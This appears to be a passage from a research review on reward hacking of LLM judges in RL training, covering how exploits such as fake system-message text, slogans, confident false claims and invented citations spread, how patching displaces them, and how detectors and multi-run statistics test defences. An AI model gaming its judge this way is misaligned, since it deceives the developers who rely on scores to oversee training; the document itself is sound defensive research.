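In two of these runs, the pattern that the judge accepted most often was blocked, but the exploit that took hold first was the same as in the original run. Patching the flaw that looked worst in a static test would therefore have improved the test result without changing which exploit the policy learned first.

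In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had taken hold first, and a different one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

With R1-Distill-Verifier as the judge, the policy moved to the exploit with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. The prediction was wrong with Qwen2.5-Math. Text imitating a system message had the highest remaining exposure, with the judge accepting it 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the imitation was accepted only slightly more often than an average answer, and it never spread. The policy moved instead to the claim about advanced methods, which ranked third. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that adjusts for the judge's average acceptance rate, but this claim ranked second on it, so that score also gave the wrong prediction.

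The delays were short because other patterns had similar exposures. The formula that the researchers fitted to the main runs predicts onset at roughly step 280 divided by exposure. If the leading pattern has an exposure of 4 and the next one 3.5 (invented figures), they should take hold at about steps 70 and 80, so blocking the leading pattern delays exploitation by only about ten steps. The formula is approximate. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploits took hold about a third earlier than it predicted.

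To gain much more time, a developer would have to reduce the exposure of every common pattern. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. A developer could therefore measure how often the hardened judge accepts each known pattern, recalculate the exposures, and look for any that remain high. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 sampled answers to estimate how often a policy produced each pattern, which is about 5% of the 76,800 answers generated in one training run.

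### When a second exploit replaces the first

Under GRPO, a pattern becomes more common if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than the average answer in their group. That average changes as an exploit spreads, so exposure at the start of training does not predict what happens afterwards.

The brace and "Thought process:" in the table both did much better than average at the start, when the judge accepted about 21% of all answers. The brace was more common and spread first. Once nearly every answer in a group is a brace, the average acceptance rate is about 69%. Another brace then gains nothing on average, but "Thought process:", at 86%, still does 17 points better.

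In four of the runs with two planted patterns, the pattern the judge accepted less readily took hold first. In three of them, the more accepted pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the more accepted pattern, so training could not reinforce it. Across the study, a second exploit took hold in six runs, and in each the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

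These replacements happened without anyone changing the judge between the two exploits. If a developer had hardened the judge against braces just after they took hold, and the braces had then disappeared, the defence might have worked, or the braces might have disappeared anyway. Only a matching run with the original judge could show which explanation was right.

The second exploits in these three runs had starting exposures of 0.9 to 1.5, lower than that of any pattern that spread in the main runs. A developer who audited only the starting policy would have judged them safe, so developers need to repeat the measurement on later checkpoints, particularly after an exploit has spread.

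### How far the blocking runs generalise

The blocking experiment is the most direct evidence that a patch can displace an exploit, but it consists of four runs with one small policy on maths problems. The planted exploits were also crude ones, such as symbols, slogans and claims without any working. An exploit that resembles a genuine solution would not belong to any of the 14 families.

Planting may also make displacement look easier than it is. Planted exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, so a policy that lost one exploit had several others available. Without planting, exposure to each known pattern would have been about 70 times too low for it to take hold as the planted ones did. In ordinary training, blocking one exploit might leave no other pattern common enough to spread soon.

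*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes exploits that were displaced without anyone deliberately planting them, although it concerns a reward model trained on preferences and not an LLM judge. During training, the method finds exploits and writes a penalty for each. The researchers retrained the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter, and the other triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new policy against the retrained model. The policy's scores on the MindEval benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits differed from those found before.

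This looks like displacement, but two policies trained against the same reward model might find different exploits by chance. To attribute the change to retraining, the researchers would need to know how much the exploits vary between repeated runs.

### A hundred rounds of patching

If a new exploit appears after one patch, a developer might still be able to patch them all eventually. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated patching in simulated rule systems. The policy writes a plan for doing well under a set of regulations, and a language model simulates the plan's consequences and calculates a score. The experiments do not involve an LLM judge grading answers.

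After each round, the system writes a new rule against every loophole that worked and adds it to the policy's instructions. A plan that breaks one of these rules earns nothing. Liu and colleagues ran this process for 100 rounds in five settings:

| Setting | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
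| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The best scores mostly came early, but loopholes kept accumulating over the full 100 rounds. In the patent and credit card settings, later plans used the same underlying exploit, reworded to comply with the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many rules restricted the visible signs of an exploit but not the mechanism that made it work. Some of the 219 loopholes may therefore be earlier ones in new words, so the count is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the policies found.

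The patches had some effect, as the pass rate in the final round was zero in four of the five settings. The accumulated rules may have closed the remaining loopholes, or they may have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The policies took longer to find their first loophole, but even with the harshest penalties they eventually found most of the loopholes that real regulators had closed.

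The nearest equivalent for an LLM judge would be adding a prompt rule after each new exploit. But a policy trained against a judge normally learns only from the scores, whereas these policies could read every patch. That may have made it easier for them to reword an exploit, so policies trained against a judge may not adapt as quickly.

### Counting errors that no detector recognises

Detectors for known exploits will miss a new one. If a developer has gold labels for a random sample, the simplest check is to count the outputs that the judge accepts but the gold labels mark as bad, and that no detector recognises. If these errors become more common after hardening, the developer can read them to see what they share. When Li and colleagues hardened their Qwen judge, these unlisted errors fell along with the empty answers, which was evidence against displacement.

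As with the total exploitation rate, a developer should compare this remainder with its level at the start of training and in a matching run with the original judge. The labelled sample also needs to be large enough to include a useful number of these outputs to read. If the remainder is 3% of outputs, a sample of 2,000 contains about 60 examples.

A switch from one exploit to another in the same family doesn't show up in the remainder. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a single string could differ from the average for that string's family by as much as 67 points. A policy could therefore switch from a string that the hardened judge rejects to another in the same family that it accepts, and both would count as the old exploit. The broad categories in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had the same weakness. The mix of failure types stayed stable, but the content of the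 failures within each type could have changed.

If the gold reward is an answer key, the count also omits flattery or padding added to correct answers.

### Comparing high-scoring outputs

A developer without gold labels can compare the outputs that score highest under the original and hardened judges. If the hardened judge's top-scoring outputs contain many more disclaimers or invented references, that feature is worth investigating. Both sets should answer the same prompts and come from the same stage of training. Testing many features will produce some false alarms. Among 40 independent features that haven't changed, tests at the 5% level will flag about two on average.

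Choosing the features in advance limits the search to exploits that someone has thought of. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, have a model find them instead:

1. They collect answers to the same prompts from a policy before and after training.
2. They train a scoring model to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set in which all the others come from the earlier policy. The model learns to give high scores to whatever training made more likely.
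3. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another model's internal activity in terms of a few active features at a time, to split each score into contributions from separate features.
4. They compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. They flag features that raise the score and exceed their usual contribution by more than two standard deviations.

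Suppose a feature for long introductions usually adds 0.3 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked examples. It is three standard deviations above its usual level, so the method flags it. A feature for helpful advice might add 1.2 on hacked examples, but if it usually adds 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the method leaves it alone. (These figures are invented.)

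Beigi and colleagues report that more than 90% of the outputs flagged using the features are hacked. Their tests covered an over-optimised synthetic reward, excessive length and excessive refusals, all with learned reward models. A developer could look for displacement by applying the first three steps to policies trained with the original and hardened judges.

The fourth step needs examples of an exploit, so it would not help with an entirely new one. The new exploit could still appear as a feature, but the method could not distinguish it from a real improvement, so a person would have to read the answers in which each large feature is most active. An exploit that both policies use equally is even harder to find, because it does not help to tell their answers apart.

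### Changing the form and keeping the content

Su restructured existing answers to test whether GPT-4o was rewarding their format. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) turns this idea into a general method, the Evaluator Stress Test, in which the judge scores ten altered versions of each output. Five change the format, for instance by removing headings, but keep the meaning. The other five keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract the main points.

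Let *F* be the average drop in score when the format changes, and *C* the average drop when the content changes. The test flags the output if *F*/(*F* + *C*) is above 0.6. For one legitimate answer, *F* was 0.08 and *C* was 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.35. For an answer that exploited format, *F* was 0.31 and *C* was −0.12, because the score rose when the content changed.

The paper states that the ratio lies between 0 and 1, but the second answer's values give 1.63. The test would still flag this answer. If *C* had been −0.40, the ratio would have been −3.4 and the test would have missed the answer, even though it would depend just as much on its format. A developer should therefore check *F* and *C* separately as well as the ratio.

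Akter and colleagues combine the stress test with a check for invalid reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores match human ratings. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, they report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall (the share of gamed outputs that the system flags). These figures match those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Another table gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full system, close to the average across the eight.

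If 17% of outputs were gamed, as in the study, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 170 gamed outputs. At those lower rates, the system would catch 128 of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

False alarms become a larger problem when a defence works well. Akter and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.2% for their detector. If a defence reduced gaming to 2%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain 20 gamed ones. The detector would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 61 others, so four in five flags would be wrong. People would need to check the flagged outputs before treating them as evidence that an exploit remained. In the study's test, a hardened judge reduced gaming only from 19.2% to 12.4%, and the detector's precision was then 71.3%.

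The stress test is weakest when an exploit survives a change of format. Akter and colleagues tested this with 150 examples of each of three such exploits. The table shows the share that each method caught:

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Match with human ratings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits of format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
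| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

If hardening the judge makes a policy switch from decorative headings to invented citations, the stress test alone will flag fewer outputs even if exploitation is as common as before. The full system does much better because it includes the comparison with human ratings, so it depends on raters who can recognise an invented citation.

### An agent that reads the training logs

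Every method so far uses samples from particular points in training. An exploit can be easier to recognise by tracking it over training, because a phrase that seems normal in one answer becomes suspicious when it spreads to most answers. Wang and colleagues used CHERRL, their environment with planted biases, to test an agent that looks for such changes.

The agent, RHDA, has access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, and measures how common it is at different steps. It then narrows down when the shortcut began to spread and examines high-scoring outputs from that period. If no proposed shortcut fits the evidence, it does not raise an alert.

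Wang and colleagues compared its estimates with the recorded onsets in six runs. They also tested a simpler monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps independently, examining three outputs and the policy's reasoning at each step.

| Planted bias | Recorded onset | RHDA | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | Missed |
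| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 332 |

RHDA detected hacking in every run, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format bias, whose recorded onset was also the least certain. Giving the simpler monitor the training scores did not help, and it still missed three runs.

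General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs, but they were less accurate about when it began. One of them estimated the start of the VerInstruct self-praise exploit to within 12 steps of the recorded onset but described it as an exploit of structured formatting. A developer relying on that alert would have noticed the problem at about the right time but defended the judge against the wrong feature.

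Hacking occurred in all six runs of this comparison, so the results do not show how often RHDA would wrongly flag a run without hacking. That rate matters when testing a defence, because the developer hopes to find no hacking. RHDA and the judges also used models from the same Qwen family, so RHDA may also mistake a displaced exploit for good work when the judge does. In the earlier study of reasoning judges, the invented refusal rules fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge in the same way.

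Wang and colleagues planted only one bias in each run, so they could not test whether RHDA would notice a second exploit replacing the first, as happened when "Thought process:" replaced the brace. An agent that stopped at the first onset would miss the second exploit.

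## Delay or prevention: how long to train, how many runs, and what to compare with

If a policy trains against a hardened judge for 300 steps and no exploit takes hold, it might never find one, or it might have found one ten steps later. The developer knows only that any exploit would take hold after step 300. Statisticians call such a run a censored observation.

Wang, who studied judges of grade-school maths, trained a policy with half a billion parameters four times against Qwen2.5-7B. Exploitation passed the chosen threshold at step 119 in one run. The other three runs ended at steps 150, 150 and 250 without passing it. There are several ways to turn these results into a typical onset:

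| Treatment of the three censored runs | Typical onset (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 119 |
| Count the last step as the onset | 161 |
| Use a model that allows for censoring | 192 |

The first two methods make onset look too early, especially for the defended runs, because those are the most likely to end without an exploit. Wang's model assumes that the logarithms of the onsets follow a bell curve. For a censored run, it uses the probability that onset comes after the last step. It also assumes that every run would eventually reach onset, so it can estimate a delay but cannot represent a judge that policies never exploit.

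*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the second method. It studies coding tasks that a policy can pass by cheating, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat. For one training recipe, the predicted median onset had zero error, probably because most real and simulated runs ended without an onset, so both medians equalled the last step. If so, the result gives no information about when cheating would have begun.

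Censoring causes a worse problem when developers stop a run because of the exploit itself. If a developer stops a defended run at step 200 because the outputs have begun to look odd, and records it as clean up to that point, the defence will look better than it is. The developer should fix the length of the runs in advance.

### Onset and plateau

Onset measures how soon a policy exploits the judge, and the plateau measures how far the exploitation eventually goes. Wang bases both on the judge's false-positive rate. The "fooled fraction" is

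*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. With the small policy and the 7B judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. That is 31 points out of a possible 84, so *h* was about 0.37. Onset is the first step at which *h* reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150.

The table gives Wang's results for the small policy with four of the judges:

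| Judge | Onset at *h* = 0.3 | Onset at *h* = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |

Replacing the 3B Qwen judge with the 3B Llama judge delayed onset at the higher threshold, 0.5, by half but left the plateau almost unchanged. Moving from the 3B to the 8B Llama judge lowered the plateau by 0.16 without clearly changing that onset. A developer who reported only onset at 0.5 would have credited the first change, which only delayed the exploit, and overlooked the benefit of the second.

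If the onset threshold is close to the plateau, the measured onset time also depends on the plateau's height. Under the 7B Qwen judge, *h* levelled off at 0.37, so a run reached 0.5 only if it drifted unusually high. Onset under this judge came seven times later than under the 3B Qwen judge at a threshold of 0.5, but only three times later at 0.3. The window used to measure the plateau also matters, because *h* was still rising under the 3B Llama judge after step 150.

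A defence can also raise the gold score throughout training without preventing its decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached a higher gold score when the judge reasoned before scoring. The score still fell as training continued, though by less than when the judge did not reason first.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

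Wang's full study covers two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges did not change during training. Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps for each pair. At regular intervals, the policy answered 200 held-out problems by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

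The judges accepted more and more answers, but the policies did not get measurably better at maths. Over 150 training steps, the 3B Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the small policy's held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. No pair's average accuracy ever rose more than four points above its starting level, which is about what chance would produce with 200 problems. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%.

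The larger policy seemed to improve more on the answers sampled during training, where its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% under the 3B Qwen judge. But training samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a policy can score better just by giving its most probable answer more often. Wang tested this by having the step-50 policies answer the held-out problems with both random sampling and greedy decoding. Accuracy on random samples had risen by 23 points, but greedy accuracy had risen by only 3.5, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 9.4. Wang found the same pattern in the other three pairs checked that had rising accuracy. Most of the apparent learning therefore came from policies giving their most probable answers more often. A developer who uses accuracy on training samples as the gold score could mistake this for evidence that a policy learns the task by training against a hardened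 judge.

Exploitation plateaued at a lower level when the judge was stronger. Wang measured a judge's strength by the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. That probability had a correlation of −0.69 with the plateau (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Exploitation also tended to start later under stronger judges, but the interval for that correlation includes zero. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of the plateau. With the small policy, the plateaus for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

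Wang's results count against the theory that a judge is safe if it is much more capable than the policy. The small policy and 3B Qwen judge had a wider gap in ability than the larger policy and 7B Qwen judge, yet exploitation reached the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner in the first pair. However, 12 pairs were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own strength.

### What a gold-reward run adds

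Accuracy may have stayed flat either because the judge rewarded the wrong answers or because the recipe could not teach this policy anything in 150 steps. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, with two runs per policy.

With correct rewards, the larger policy gained 5.4 points in greedy accuracy on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe can improve this policy, so its lack of progress under the judges was probably due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is not a detectable improvement, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not evidence against them.

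For the larger policy, the control is more informative about weak judges than strong ones. At step 150, the policy's accuracy on the 200 problems was 65% with the gold reward but only 43% with the 1.5B Qwen judge. It was 59% with the 3B judge and 61% with the 7B judge, close enough to 65% that chance might explain the differences.

A developer testing a defence needs the same control. If quality stays flat under the hardened judge but rises with the gold reward, the judge is probably failing to reward good work. If quality stays flat under both, the experiment can't show whether the judge is useful for training, and the developer needs a longer run, an easier task or a more capable policy.

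### What ten runs can show

Li and colleagues saw no collapse in ten runs with their hardened judge on either maths dataset. With the original judge, five of ten runs collapsed on one dataset and three of ten on the other. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the hardened judge is safe.

If each run has a probability *p* of collapsing, the chance that all ten stay clean is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 26%, so ten clean runs are compatible with a defence that fails in about a quarter of runs.

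| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Each bound applies only to the length of training tested. Fifty-nine clean runs of 300 steps give no direct evidence about step 400.

Whether a defence helps is a separate question, which Fisher's exact test can address. On the first dataset, five of the 20 runs collapsed, all of them among the ten undefended runs. If the choice of judge made no difference, the probability that all five would fall in that group is 1.6%. Counting the equally extreme opposite result gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. The second dataset had three collapses against none, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.21 and would not be convincing alone. Combining the datasets gives eight collapses in 20 undefended runs against none in 20 defended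 runs, and a *p*-value of about 0.003.

Small experiments can easily miss a defence that works. With three runs per judge, even the clearest possible result, three collapses against none, has a *p*-value of 0.10. If half of all undefended runs collapse and the defence prevents every collapse, an experiment with ten runs per judge will reach a *p*-value below 0.05 only 62% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time for 20 runs per judge.

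Sorting runs into "collapsed" and "clean" discards information. If the cutoff is 200, a run with 190 accepted wrong answers counts the same as a run with ten. Li and colleagues therefore also used a rank test to compare the number of false positives per run. Pairing each of the ten undefended runs with each of the ten defended runs gives 100 pairs. The undefended run had more false positives in about 97 of them on the first dataset and 94 on the second. The one-sided *p*-values were 0.0002 and 0.0006, far smaller than those from counting collapses. This is strong evidence that hardening usually reduces exploitation, but it doesn't rule out an occasional collapse, so the 26% bound still applies.

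The unit to count is the training run. A single run may produce thousands of answers, but they come from one policy as it trains and will tend to share the same exploit. Treating the answers as independent would make the evidence for a defence look far stronger than it is.

Onset also varies from run to run. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. A comparison with five runs per judge could therefore easily miss a defence that delays onset by a quarter. The delays of 10 and 20 steps that Lyu and colleagues saw after blocking an exploit each come from a single pair of runs, and the researchers measured exploitation only every ten steps.

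### What to compare with

A useful comparison has at least three arms, all starting from the same policy:

- The original judge, which the policy must actually exploit, as it failed to do in Li and colleagues' runs with Omni-Judge.
- The hardened judge, with every other setting unchanged.
- A gold reward, which shows how much the policy could have learned from correct scores.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use a similar design for monitors that penalise cheating. They run each condition ten times and compare it with the untrained model, a model trained without the loophole and a model trained with the loophole but no monitor. They also include a monitor that uses the true labels, which shows how well the intervention would work if detection were perfect. They train for 200 or 400 steps, depending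 on the task, to give any hacking that begins time to develop fully.

Developers should give each arm the same amount of optimisation and measure it in both steps and KL divergence. If a hardened judge only slows the policy's movement, onset will come after more steps but at about the same KL divergence. In Wang's comparison of two policy–judge pairs, the policy under the stronger judge reached the 0.3 threshold after 2.6 times as many steps and at 2.3 times the divergence, so slower movement does not explain most of the difference. However, the two pairs also had different policies, and Wang had suitable KL data for only two of the four runs with the stronger judge.

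Step counts from different studies are not comparable. Li and colleagues' runs of 500 steps produced 8,000 answers each, while Lyu and colleagues' runs of 300 steps produced 76,800. Comparing the number of answers is not enough either, because the learning rate determines how far each answer moves the policy.

Developers should also set the thresholds and scoring rules before training. Wang recorded a specification before each stage. The first one required a particular marker before the final answer, but some policies stopped writing the marker, so the scoring program counted correct answers as wrong. Wang changed the rule, rescored the runs and reported the change. Without a written record, readers could not tell such a correction from a choice that favoured the desired result.

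The definition of failure should include policies that stop doing the task. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if cheating answers outnumber correct ones, or if the rate of correct answers falls below half the original model's. The second condition would catch a policy that writes almost nothing, even if the hardened judge gives it no reward.

The prompts must be hard enough for exploits to spread. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, no exploit spread on easy prompts, even though the judge rewarded some patterns more than nine times per step at the start. On hard prompts, patterns rewarded about twice per step did spread. A defence tested only on easy prompts could therefore appear to work when no exploit would have spread without it.

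The order of the prompts also affects when the exploit starts. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orders, and in real training the exploit started on average 96.6% later with these than with four ordinary orders. If the defended and undefended runs use different orders, that difference alone could roughly double the time before the exploit starts. Using the same set of orders for both removes this source of error, though the random sampling of answers still causes variation.

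### Cost, and what one run can support

For small models, a proper comparison takes little compute. Wang's whole study took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors, and a set of four runs of the small policy against a new judge took 2.5 to 4.4 hours. At that rate, ten runs with each of two judges and two with a gold reward would take 14 to 24 hours. Deng and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy took about 49 A100-hours each, so the same 22 runs would take nearly 1,100.

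Developers can save some of this by stopping the undefended runs soon after onset, if they don't need to compare plateaus or final quality. Simulation may also help. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a smaller model, which took about 133 A100-hours in total. It predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%. But they tested it on changes in model size, prompt order, learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, and not on changes to the reward, so the simulator's accuracy for a hardened judge is unknown.

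A team that can do only one large run should be careful about crediting the defence with the result. Zhou trained a Gemma policy five times with the same recipe and no defence. The judge's pass rate began at about 65% each time. It rose to between 81% and 86% in three runs but ended at 60% and 64% in the other two, while accuracy stayed near 24% throughout. If a team had added a useless patch and got one of the last two results, the patch would have seemed to work.

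An earlier run that went wrong can serve as the undefended arm if its settings were the same, but using it biases the comparison because the team hardened the judge in response to that run. If exploitation is as rare as in Su's experiment (one run in 16), the next run would probably have been clean even without the defence. Repeating the comparison with a smaller policy gives better evidence that the defence works, although the result may not carry over to the large policy.

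A single run in which the policy exploits the hardened judge is still enough to disprove the claim that the defence prevents exploitation in that setting.

A single clean run can also support a claim about the policy it produced. If reliable gold labels show no exploits in a random sample of 2,000 outputs, that checkpoint's true exploit rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.15%. That may be all the team needs to know before releasing the checkpoint, but it is not evidence that the same defence would work in the next training run.
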